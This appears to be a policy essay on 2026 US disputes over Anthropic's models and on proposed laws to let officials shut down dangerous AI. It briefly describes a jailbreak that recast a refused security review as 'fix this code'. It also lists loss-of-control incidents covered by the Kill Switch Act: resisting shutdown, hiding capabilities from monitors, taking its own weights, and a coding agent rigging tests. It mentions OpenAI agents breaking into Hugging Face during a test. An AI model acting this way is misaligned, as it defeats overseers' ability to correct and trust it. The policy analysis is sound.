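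The government changed its account of the danger during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during a military operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that made no such claim and discussed only the risk in future versions of the model. Government lawyers also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids.

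On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has broader wording. The act covers the risk that any person will sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, neither of which requires bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, called the result a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement".

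Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company trains every new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Their point about the technology is fair, but it applies to every AI supplier. The Pentagon had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

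| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent needed | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Required beforehand | Enough afterwards, given the urgency |
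| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts disagreed instead about motive. Amodei refused the contract term and published the refusal on the same day, so timing alone cannot show whether the refusal or its publication provoked Hegseth. The refusal plausibly explains removing Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, but it is a much weaker explanation for ordering every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on non-military work. Lin's account fits the evidence better for that broader order.

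Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, considered how the ruling would affect the next supplier. Under the majority's reading, any company that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes can be labelled a national security threat. A company that wants to replace Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to offer no restrictions.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that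 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic has unusually broad support, including a joint brief from EFF and the Cato Institute and other briefs from the ACLU, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians.

None of this will decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to watch Americans. Lin wrote in March that such questions were not for the court to decide in this case. Huddleston (2026) agreed in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*. She wanted Congress to answer them, partly by limiting what agencies may do with the data they hold.

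### Eighteen days in June

The White House meanwhile issued an executive order on 2 June that set up its voluntary review of frontier models, asking companies to submit them for testing 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut that period from 90 days, according to Chatham House. Three days later, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. This extended the government's position in its dispute with Anthropic to the whole industry.

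Anthropic took part in the voluntary system. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, before its release. But at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it withdrew the models from everyone.

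On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the directive altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. By then OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly because the government asked it to.

The directive mentioned only foreigners, but American customers lost the models too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this was the real aim, and that officials used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off. It quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to "pause releasing the latest models". This supports the argument, because a pause would have affected everyone. But Commerce may have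 wanted a narrower ban and not realised how Anthropic would have to carry it out.

### What had gone wrong with Fable 5?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's version. In Rozenshtein's summary of it, a "highly credible trusted partner", reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic refused. By Sacks's account, the government then imposed export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. He complained that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

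Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. The government had known about them before the release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. The company also disputed that officials had asked first. It said, as CEPA reports, that it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and no real request to cooperate.

Anthropic gave the research paper behind the jailbreak dispute to Katie Moussouris, a well-known cybersecurity expert. The researchers had taken open-source programs with known security holes, added code with deliberate flaws, and asked several models to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code". Moussouris saw nothing alarming in this, because people who defend computer systems look for flaws and repair them every day. She concluded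 that the controls would harm American cybersecurity.

Anthropic chose the reviewer, which is a reason for some caution. The ordinary wording of the request also does not prove that the jailbreak was harmless. If Fable 5 would expose a program's weak points to anyone who asked for a repair instead of a security review, an attacker could make the same request. How much this mattered depends on whether Fable 5 was better at finding such flaws than the models that stayed on sale, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check.

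The timing slightly supports Sacks. The official who spoke to Axios said the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks, and Commerce lifted the directive after 18 days. But a desire to end an embarrassing dispute would explain the timing equally well.

The charge that officials singled out Anthropic is also only partly convincing. In June EFF complained that models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary system, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right about the company. Two weeks later, though, OpenAI was restricting its own models under government pressure. If Sacks is right that Anthropic received a request before an order, the government treated the two companies fairly similarly, and the difference was that OpenAI agreed. Anthropic's account, if correct, would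 mean that the government did treat them differently.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Commerce did not say publicly which legal power it was using, but Rozenshtein thought it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations. These rules implement the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and apply to "technology" as well as physical goods. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security would usually extend them by publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. It can skip these steps by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence for a particular product. The requirement takes effect immediately and applies only to that company. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

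The directive could apply to people in California because of the deemed-export rule. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts American citizens and permanent residents but covers people on work visas, so Anthropic would need a licence before a researcher on a visa could work on a controlled model.

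That leaves the question of what Anthropic was exporting. There are three candidates:

- The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. They fit the legal definition of technology best, but customers never receive them. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. A control on the weights would therefore restrict foreign employees and leave foreign customers alone.
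- The model's answers. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks, so some answers could qualify. This would justify a ban on every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous ones back, and the two sides disagreed about exactly that.
- Access to the running model. This matches the directive as Anthropic described it, and it has the weakest basis in law. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet.

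In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which it would have had little reason to do if existing law already reached that far. The Trump administration had also weakened its own position by rescinding President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put model weights on the control list. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" facially plausible. That seems about right for the weights and perhaps some answers, but generous for a ban on all foreign use.

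A company asking a judge to decide this would have a harder time than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Lin relied heavily on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or go beyond a statute. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from that kind of review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted plainly outside their legal authority. But the second argument seldom succeeds. Anthropic made it against the president's order, and it was the only one of the company's five claims in California that Lin rejected outright.

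Courts are also slow compared with an "is informed" letter. Lin issued the preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic's complaint, which is quick for a federal court, but the June directive lasted only 18 days. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on the designation, even on an expedited schedule. Commerce could therefore take a model off the market for several weeks and restore it before any judge had considered whether the order was legal.

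### The Defense Production Act, for and against safety limits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. The act also lets the government demand information from companies that matter to national defence. President Biden used it in his October 2023 executive order on AI to create the first federal safety mandate for frontier models. Developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

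Thirteen months later Hegseth threatened to use the same act to remove limits that Anthropic considered necessary for safety, whereas Biden had used it to find out whether models were dangerous. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the 24 February meeting, described the threat in the California case, and the government did not dispute it. The threat also undercut the designation that followed because, as Lin pointed out, the act would have applied to Anthropic on the grounds that the country needed its product, while the designation treated that product as too dangerous to keep.

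Hegseth could have made the same threat under the Defense Production Act if Biden had never signed his order. The order's requirement to report on AI safety rested on the act's power to collect information. The threat would most naturally have relied on a separate power, which Congress granted in 1950, to make companies put defence orders first. So although the wartime production law is now used for much more than steel and tanks, the threat was not a case of function creep from Biden's order.

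The order may have made it seem normal to apply the act to AI developers, though nobody has shown that it did. Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court had to decide whether a right to be first in the queue for a product includes a right to demand a different product. Compared with the record of delayed-notice warrants, this is weak evidence of creep. It is better evidence that a broad emergency law can be useful to officials as a threat even when they are unsure what it allows.

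### Older powers and new safety laws

Officials used AI security as a very flexible power in 2026. They stretched "supply chain risk" to cover a disagreement over contract terms, and they used an export rule to withdraw a product from Americans. The power had limits. Lin struck down the ban on unrelated business, other agencies could keep using Claude, and Commerce dropped its directive in less than three weeks.

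But none of these powers came from a safety mandate. No state's frontier law played a part, and the president only asked for cooperation in the executive order of 2 June. Defenders of safety laws can fairly reply that the United States had almost no federal AI safety law in 2026, and that the lack of one did not protect Anthropic from either department. The Pentagon case is an especially poor fit for the critics' warning, because the government was punishing a company for keeping safety limits, one of which would have protected Americans from surveillance.

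Critics take the same facts as a warning about who would enforce a new law. Lin found that the Pentagon's security reasons were a pretext, and the people who gave those reasons would help run any federal power to stop unsafe models. In June the government cited safety, and outsiders still cannot tell whether it was sincere. If a statute had let officials withdraw any model they considered too dangerous, Commerce could have sent the same letter without relying on a doubtful theory about exports. It would have had a much stronger legal basis and perhaps no more evidence. This does not settle whether Congress could write a statute that avoids the problem.

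By contrast, a duty to publish a safety plan would have been of little use to Hegseth or Lutnick in these disputes, because they wanted control over how people used Anthropic's models and who could have them.

OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 may be the year's most worrying event for civil liberties, though it is also the hardest to interpret. The company may have shared the government's concerns about hacking. But the decision also fits Londoño's warning about "voluntary" schemes, because a competitor had just lost its best products overnight.

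The two lawsuits also show how much the wording of a security law can matter. The Pentagon had made one decision about one company, for the same stated reasons under both laws. It lost under the narrower law, because Lin could use the terms "adversary" and "subvert" to limit what it did. The D.C. Circuit had very little basis for doing the same under the broader terms "any person" and "manipulate."

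## Would an act of Congress limit that power or enlarge it?

In 2026 officials had to rely on procurement and export law because Congress had never set out what they could do about a dangerous AI model. Four proposals would set this out. They differ most in how much officials would have to prove, and to whom, before a model is switched off.

The shortest bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

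Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, report accidents and undergo audits by licensed private firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July the two introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which grew out of this draft and includes an emergency power for the Commerce Department.

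The oldest of the four proposals is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers to give their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing. Anthropic wrote the last, a confidential draft that it circulated on Capitol Hill and Politico published on 16 October 2026.

| | Kill Switch Act | Great American AI Act draft, now the FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's draft |
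|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed catastrophe |
| Who decides | Homeland Security secretary | Commerce secretary | Energy Department runs the tests | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Evidence | The secretary's own determination, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Written finding; a preliminary determination for a provisional order | Whether the developer has taken part and handed over what Energy requested | Commerce's case, which the judge weighs without deference |
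| Company's review | Reconsideration by the secretary; D.C. Circuit | Court challenge after the order | Ordinary court challenge | Court hearing on Commerce's request |
| Duration | No limit | Provisional order, then a full one | Sales ban lasts until the developer complies; programme ends after seven years | Set by the court |
| Penalty | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | $1 million per violation in the June draft | At least $1 million a day | Contempt of court for defying an order |
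| Status in early December 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee | House Energy and Commerce Committee | Senate Commerce Committee | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |

### What counts as a catastrophe, or as losing control

The FRONTIER Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same figures. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) traces the figures to California law and adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

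Even with these numbers, somebody has to estimate how likely the harm is and decide whether it is "imminent". No model has ever caused a disaster of this size, so there is no record for calculating the odds. Who makes that judgement matters much more than the small differences in wording. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be a cabinet secretary, and under Anthropic's draft it would be a judge.

The Kill Switch Act covers four kinds of incident. In the first, a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. In the third, it hides "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator".

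That last definition has no minimum level of harm. An AI coding agent that quietly rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes has pursued a goal nobody intended, and software teams routinely deal with such behavior. The bill gives more alarming examples, such as a model obtaining its own weights, but they do not narrow the definition. "Intention" is also hard to apply because researchers have no settled way to establish what a model intends.

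The main protection against a shutdown over a trivial incident is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court could use those words to strike down a shutdown over a rigged software test. But they limit what the secretary may order and do little to limit when the secretary may step in.

The secretary would also help decide which companies the law covers. As written, it applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to operators that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary would have to update both definitions by rule every year, considering costs to small businesses, national security and any other factors "the Secretary determines relevant". Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, a new definition of the covered systems would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution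 approving it. That process is slow, and the threshold could become outdated as developers learn to do more with less computing, but officials could not broaden the law's coverage on their own.

A less noticed clause of the Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the secretary identifies as risking a covered incident or a violation of law or the company's terms of service. Breaking a website's terms of service is far less serious than a rogue AI. The bill does not make clear whether the secretary could demand such suspensions outside an emergency, and Congress should settle that before passing it.

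The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the broadest list of dangers. Its "adverse AI incidents" range from loss of control to "a significant erosion of civil liberties" and harm to competition and labour markets. This breadth is less worrying than it looks, because the list mostly defines what the Energy Department would study. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would receive formal risk reports and that the sales ban would apply to developers who did not comply with the programme, so one that cooperated fully could still release its model after an alarming report.

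The bill's critics worry more about what would come next. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the testing requirement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. The bill supports that prediction, because it would require the Energy Department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. If the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, the department would also have to develop options that could include nationalisation. Congress would still have to vote for any of these measures, so the government's power would grow much more openly than it did through the reinterpretation of section 215.

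### The June jailbreak under each bill

The Fable 5 dispute is a useful test because the danger was uncertain and officials were in a hurry. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) describes how, within 24 hours, Amazon's chief executive took the reported jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Commerce Department then sent its letter.

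Under the Kill Switch Act, the government would probably have lacked the authority to act. The secretary can issue an order only after an incident, and nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials could have argued that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer never intended. But researchers found the jailbreak while testing the model, and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its flaws.

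Anthropic would have had another defence. The revenue test counts money earned "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means revenue from each model separately, Fable 5 would be exempt because it had only just gone on sale. But the law would then never apply to a model in the year of its release, which is surely not what Lieu and Moran want.

If the secretary had signed an order despite a weak legal case, Anthropic would still have had to stop running the model first. It would then have had 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have had five days to answer. If the secretary did not answer, the request would have failed. Anthropic could also have gone to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but that court spent more than six months on the Pentagon's designation and refused to suspend it in the meantime. Defying the order for 18 days, as long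 as the real directive lasted, could have led to fines of up to $360 million, although the bill requires a hearing before any fine.

The FRONTIER Act would have made it easiest for the government to act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Commerce secretary could restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Secretary Howard Lutnick could therefore have moved quickly and withdrawn Fable 5 from Americans openly instead of through a rule about foreigners.

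But to make the order last, Lutnick would have had to explain in writing why the jailbreak threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. That would have been an obstacle because the government, Londoño wrote, had relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic could also have challenged the written finding in court, and independent experts could have criticized it publicly if Commerce had published it.

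Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would have tested Fable 5 before release, using attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expected from criminals. The tests might have found the flaw, but Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak even after American and British officials had examined the model in a voluntary review. Once the jailbreak was known, the department could have demanded more data or the model's weights. Anthropic could not legally have kept selling the model if it refused, but if it complied fully, the department would have had no obvious way to take the model off the market. A hostile department could still have used its discretion over these requests to keep asking for more.

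Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of a cyberattack with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department and would have had to consider the harm an order would do to Anthropic, its users and the public. On the public evidence, the government would probably have lost.

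Yet Lutnick might not have needed to go to court. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the blocking power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". The draft bars other agencies and officials from suspending models, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), but the June letter came from Commerce, which the draft puts in charge. If Cimino is right about the draft, Commerce could send another letter under existing law instead of facing a demanding judge under the new one.

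The Kill Switch Act has the same gap. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act but leave export law unchanged. A new statute with strict conditions limits officials only if it also stops them from achieving the same result by easier means, and neither proposal does that.

### Is a formal veto better than an informal one?

Londoño thought the improvised controls might be worse than an "FDA for AI" but still opposed creating one. An agency that clears models for release would probably fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. It would also be likely to punish companies the administration disliked, harming their workers and investors. Londoño thought the danger of retaliation was especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive content.

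A formal process would probably produce better decisions, as Londoño thought, but it might also produce many more restrictions. The informal system has so far reached two companies, whereas a licensing agency would have to rule on every frontier model.

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants mandatory review before release. Sexton (2026) responded in *Check Before Launch* to the charge that this would give the government a standing veto, saying that a veto is "already the status quo". Sexton asked whether a phone call about a jailbreak of OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 would have led to an order like the one in June. If nobody can answer that, neither the companies nor the public can tell whether a decision was about safety. Sexton wanted blocking decisions to be time-bound, reversible where possible and as transparent as practicable.

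Sexton also thought the FRONTIER Act would leave a gap. Private auditors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but nobody would have to decide before release whether a model was fit for the public. A critic of licensing would consider that omission one of the bill's better features.

The present veto is less secure than the word "already" suggests. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the directive, arguing that it "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as Rasser reported. Legion relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's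 emergency tariffs.

Rasser took this as a reason for Congress to authorise the power clearly. Someone worried about executive power could draw the opposite conclusion, because officials who might lose in court have a reason to use the power sparingly and settle quickly. A clear statute would remove the legal doubt that restrains them, so critics should want strong protections in exchange.

Rasser did offer some. A new agency would review models for 30 days before release, mostly in parallel with the developer's own testing. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and closer monitoring, while only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and an order would lapse if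 officials missed a deadline. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, if the secretary misses the deadline for reconsideration, the matter is decided against the company.

Rasser answered the objection that industry would capture such an agency by saying that capture had already happened in June, when the result depended on which chief executive had "which secretary's cell phone number". That description is fair, but it does not follow that a statutory agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system, as Rasser also claimed. A rival can exploit an informal system when it has a friend in office and a case to present, but companies can work every day to influence a permanent agency that writes standards and accredits evaluators.

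In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro rejected approval before release because technical decisions would "inevitably become political ones". Castro asked readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial models. With a licensing agency, the administration could have threatened the company's next public release as well as its military business.

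The four proposals would work differently in that situation. Under the Kill Switch Act, a refusal to change a contract is not a covered incident. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have seen the evidence before the government acted. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to sign a finding about mass casualties to help Hegseth win a contract dispute, which an official might hesitate to do. But officials can threaten an order more easily than they can issue one, and a company with a release due in a month may give in before anyone has to sign anything.

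Funding affects this argument more than either side admits. The government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about 30 staff, according to Rasser, and Sexton put its budget at $15 million, against the $100 million a year that Third Way recommends. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a testing programme without any new funding. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce it, the Great American AI Act would be "just words on paper". The danger for civil liberties is instead that an agency with the power to stop a model but no ability to examine one will depend on tips from outsiders, as Commerce did in June.

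### Anthropic's case for a power to block models

In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules, Dario Amodei called the ban "too blunt" and wanted a federal law that would make developers disclose how they test their models and reduce risks. By June 2026 his company thought disclosure was no longer enough. Quartz (2026) reported that the company called on Congress "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" because frontier models could cause mass harm. It argued that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments.

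The argument rests on the fact that a published safety plan may reveal that a company is about to release something dangerous, but gives nobody the authority to stop the release. A lawsuit afterwards is a poor remedy if the harm could be a pandemic. The argument deserves some attention when a company makes it about its own products, particularly as Anthropic kept supporting a legal power to block releases after the government had withdrawn two of the company's models.

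Its October draft was much more guarded. Cimino said that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power when they need it. Cimino compared the court step to emergency procedures for workplace safety and chemical hazards.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down before arguing about it, through a formal mechanism that companies could quickly challenge in court. He pointed out that the workplace law lets the government get a temporary order from a judge without notifying the employer.

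That last point also supports Anthropic's side, because it shows that court review can be quick. A judge who hears only the government is a weak check, as the phone records programme showed. But the developer would learn about this order at once and could answer it within days. The draft could keep its court requirement and add such a procedure.

Nathan Calvin of Encode raised a narrower problem. The draft would require the judge to consider the harm done by blocking a model, but it does not mention the harm done by leaving the model on the market. Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent risk of catastrophe, so the judge would know about the danger. But explicitly telling the judge to weigh only one side could decide a close case, and the wording would be easy to correct.

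### Who gains from the rules?

When a large AI company asks for regulation, many people suspect it wants to write the rules for its own benefit. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Anthropic published its June proposals while fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to go public, and called the timing deliberate.

The bills don't fit well with the usual suspicion that big companies welcome costly rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. The Kill Switch Act and the Great American AI Act draft each set a revenue threshold of $500 million, so the heaviest duties would fall on the incumbents. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such threshold and would cover open-source releases, but only a very well-funded developer can train a model with 10^26 operations.

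Incumbents could gain more from weak supervision. Under Anthropic's draft, developers would pay the evaluators who examined them, and the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe.

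A safety critic sees that last restriction as industry capture, while a civil libertarian may see it as a sensible limit on officials. Both can be right, because the restriction keeps the agency from writing standards and then stretching them, but with state laws overridden, only Congress could then strengthen the rules.

Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That seems the most likely explanation, and it makes the draft unusual evidence. Anthropic has direct experience of how officials use vague powers, and the law it drafted provides for review by a judge, a short list of dangers and no deference. It also has billions of dollars at stake in avoiding another shutdown. Londoño, who has no model to sell, would recognise many of the same protections.

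### What could pass before January

Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. "It can be done," he told Bloomberg Government on 9 November. House Democrats elected him caucus chair nine days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the bill fails, it will expire with this Congress, but Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic House and well placed to reintroduce it.

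The FRONTIER Act's biggest obstacle is its treatment of state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lieu would reject a federal standard that states could not exceed, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter" in June. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. No revised bill had appeared by the end of the month.

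Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws in its own draft, which Cimino conceded was "not precise enough." He said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025.

The Kill Switch Act is therefore the bill that supporters are actively pushing this month, and it still needs work. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once OpenAI's agents broke into another company, but the model was still unreleased. As written, the bill might not let the secretary respond to the incident that Lieu has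 used to promote it, but could let the secretary respond to a coding agent that cheats on a test. Congress usually looks for such mistakes in committee hearings, and a lame-duck session leaves little time for hearings.

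## Do safety rules require watching the people who use AI?

To obey the Kill Switch Act's clause on suspending users, a company would have to see what those users were doing. The big chatbot companies already can, because most commercial AI services receive each message as readable text. OpenAI tells customers in its *Usage policies* (2026) that it monitors compliance with its rules and enforces them.

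Whether a safety mandate adds to this watching depends on the danger it targets. A developer can work with biologists to test whether a model can help design a virus, without watching any customers, but to stop a particular customer from designing one, it has to notice what that customer is doing. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for LawAI, makes the same distinction and treats deliberate misuse as the risk that makes user privacy an issue.

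### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT users. Software scans what they write and how they behave. It compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones and sorts text by how dangerous it looks. When the software flags a conversation, trained staff review it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for further investigation. If OpenAI then sees an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, it tells the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal cannot undo a report already made to the police.

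In June 2025 this system flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to tell the police, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that eight months later Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

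Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, saying the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because people do not always mention a target, a method and a date. O'Leary said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

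The software and the reviewers had identified the right person, so the main failure was in deciding what to do next. A lower threshold might have saved eight lives. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked just as alarming that June and belonged to people who never hurt anyone, so it is hard to say how much harm a lower threshold would do.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, but did not say how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, and will decide for itself what to include.

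One case that OpenAI cited shows how hard these referrals are to judge. A Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. The chatbot's replies might show whether he was planning a murder or writing a story.

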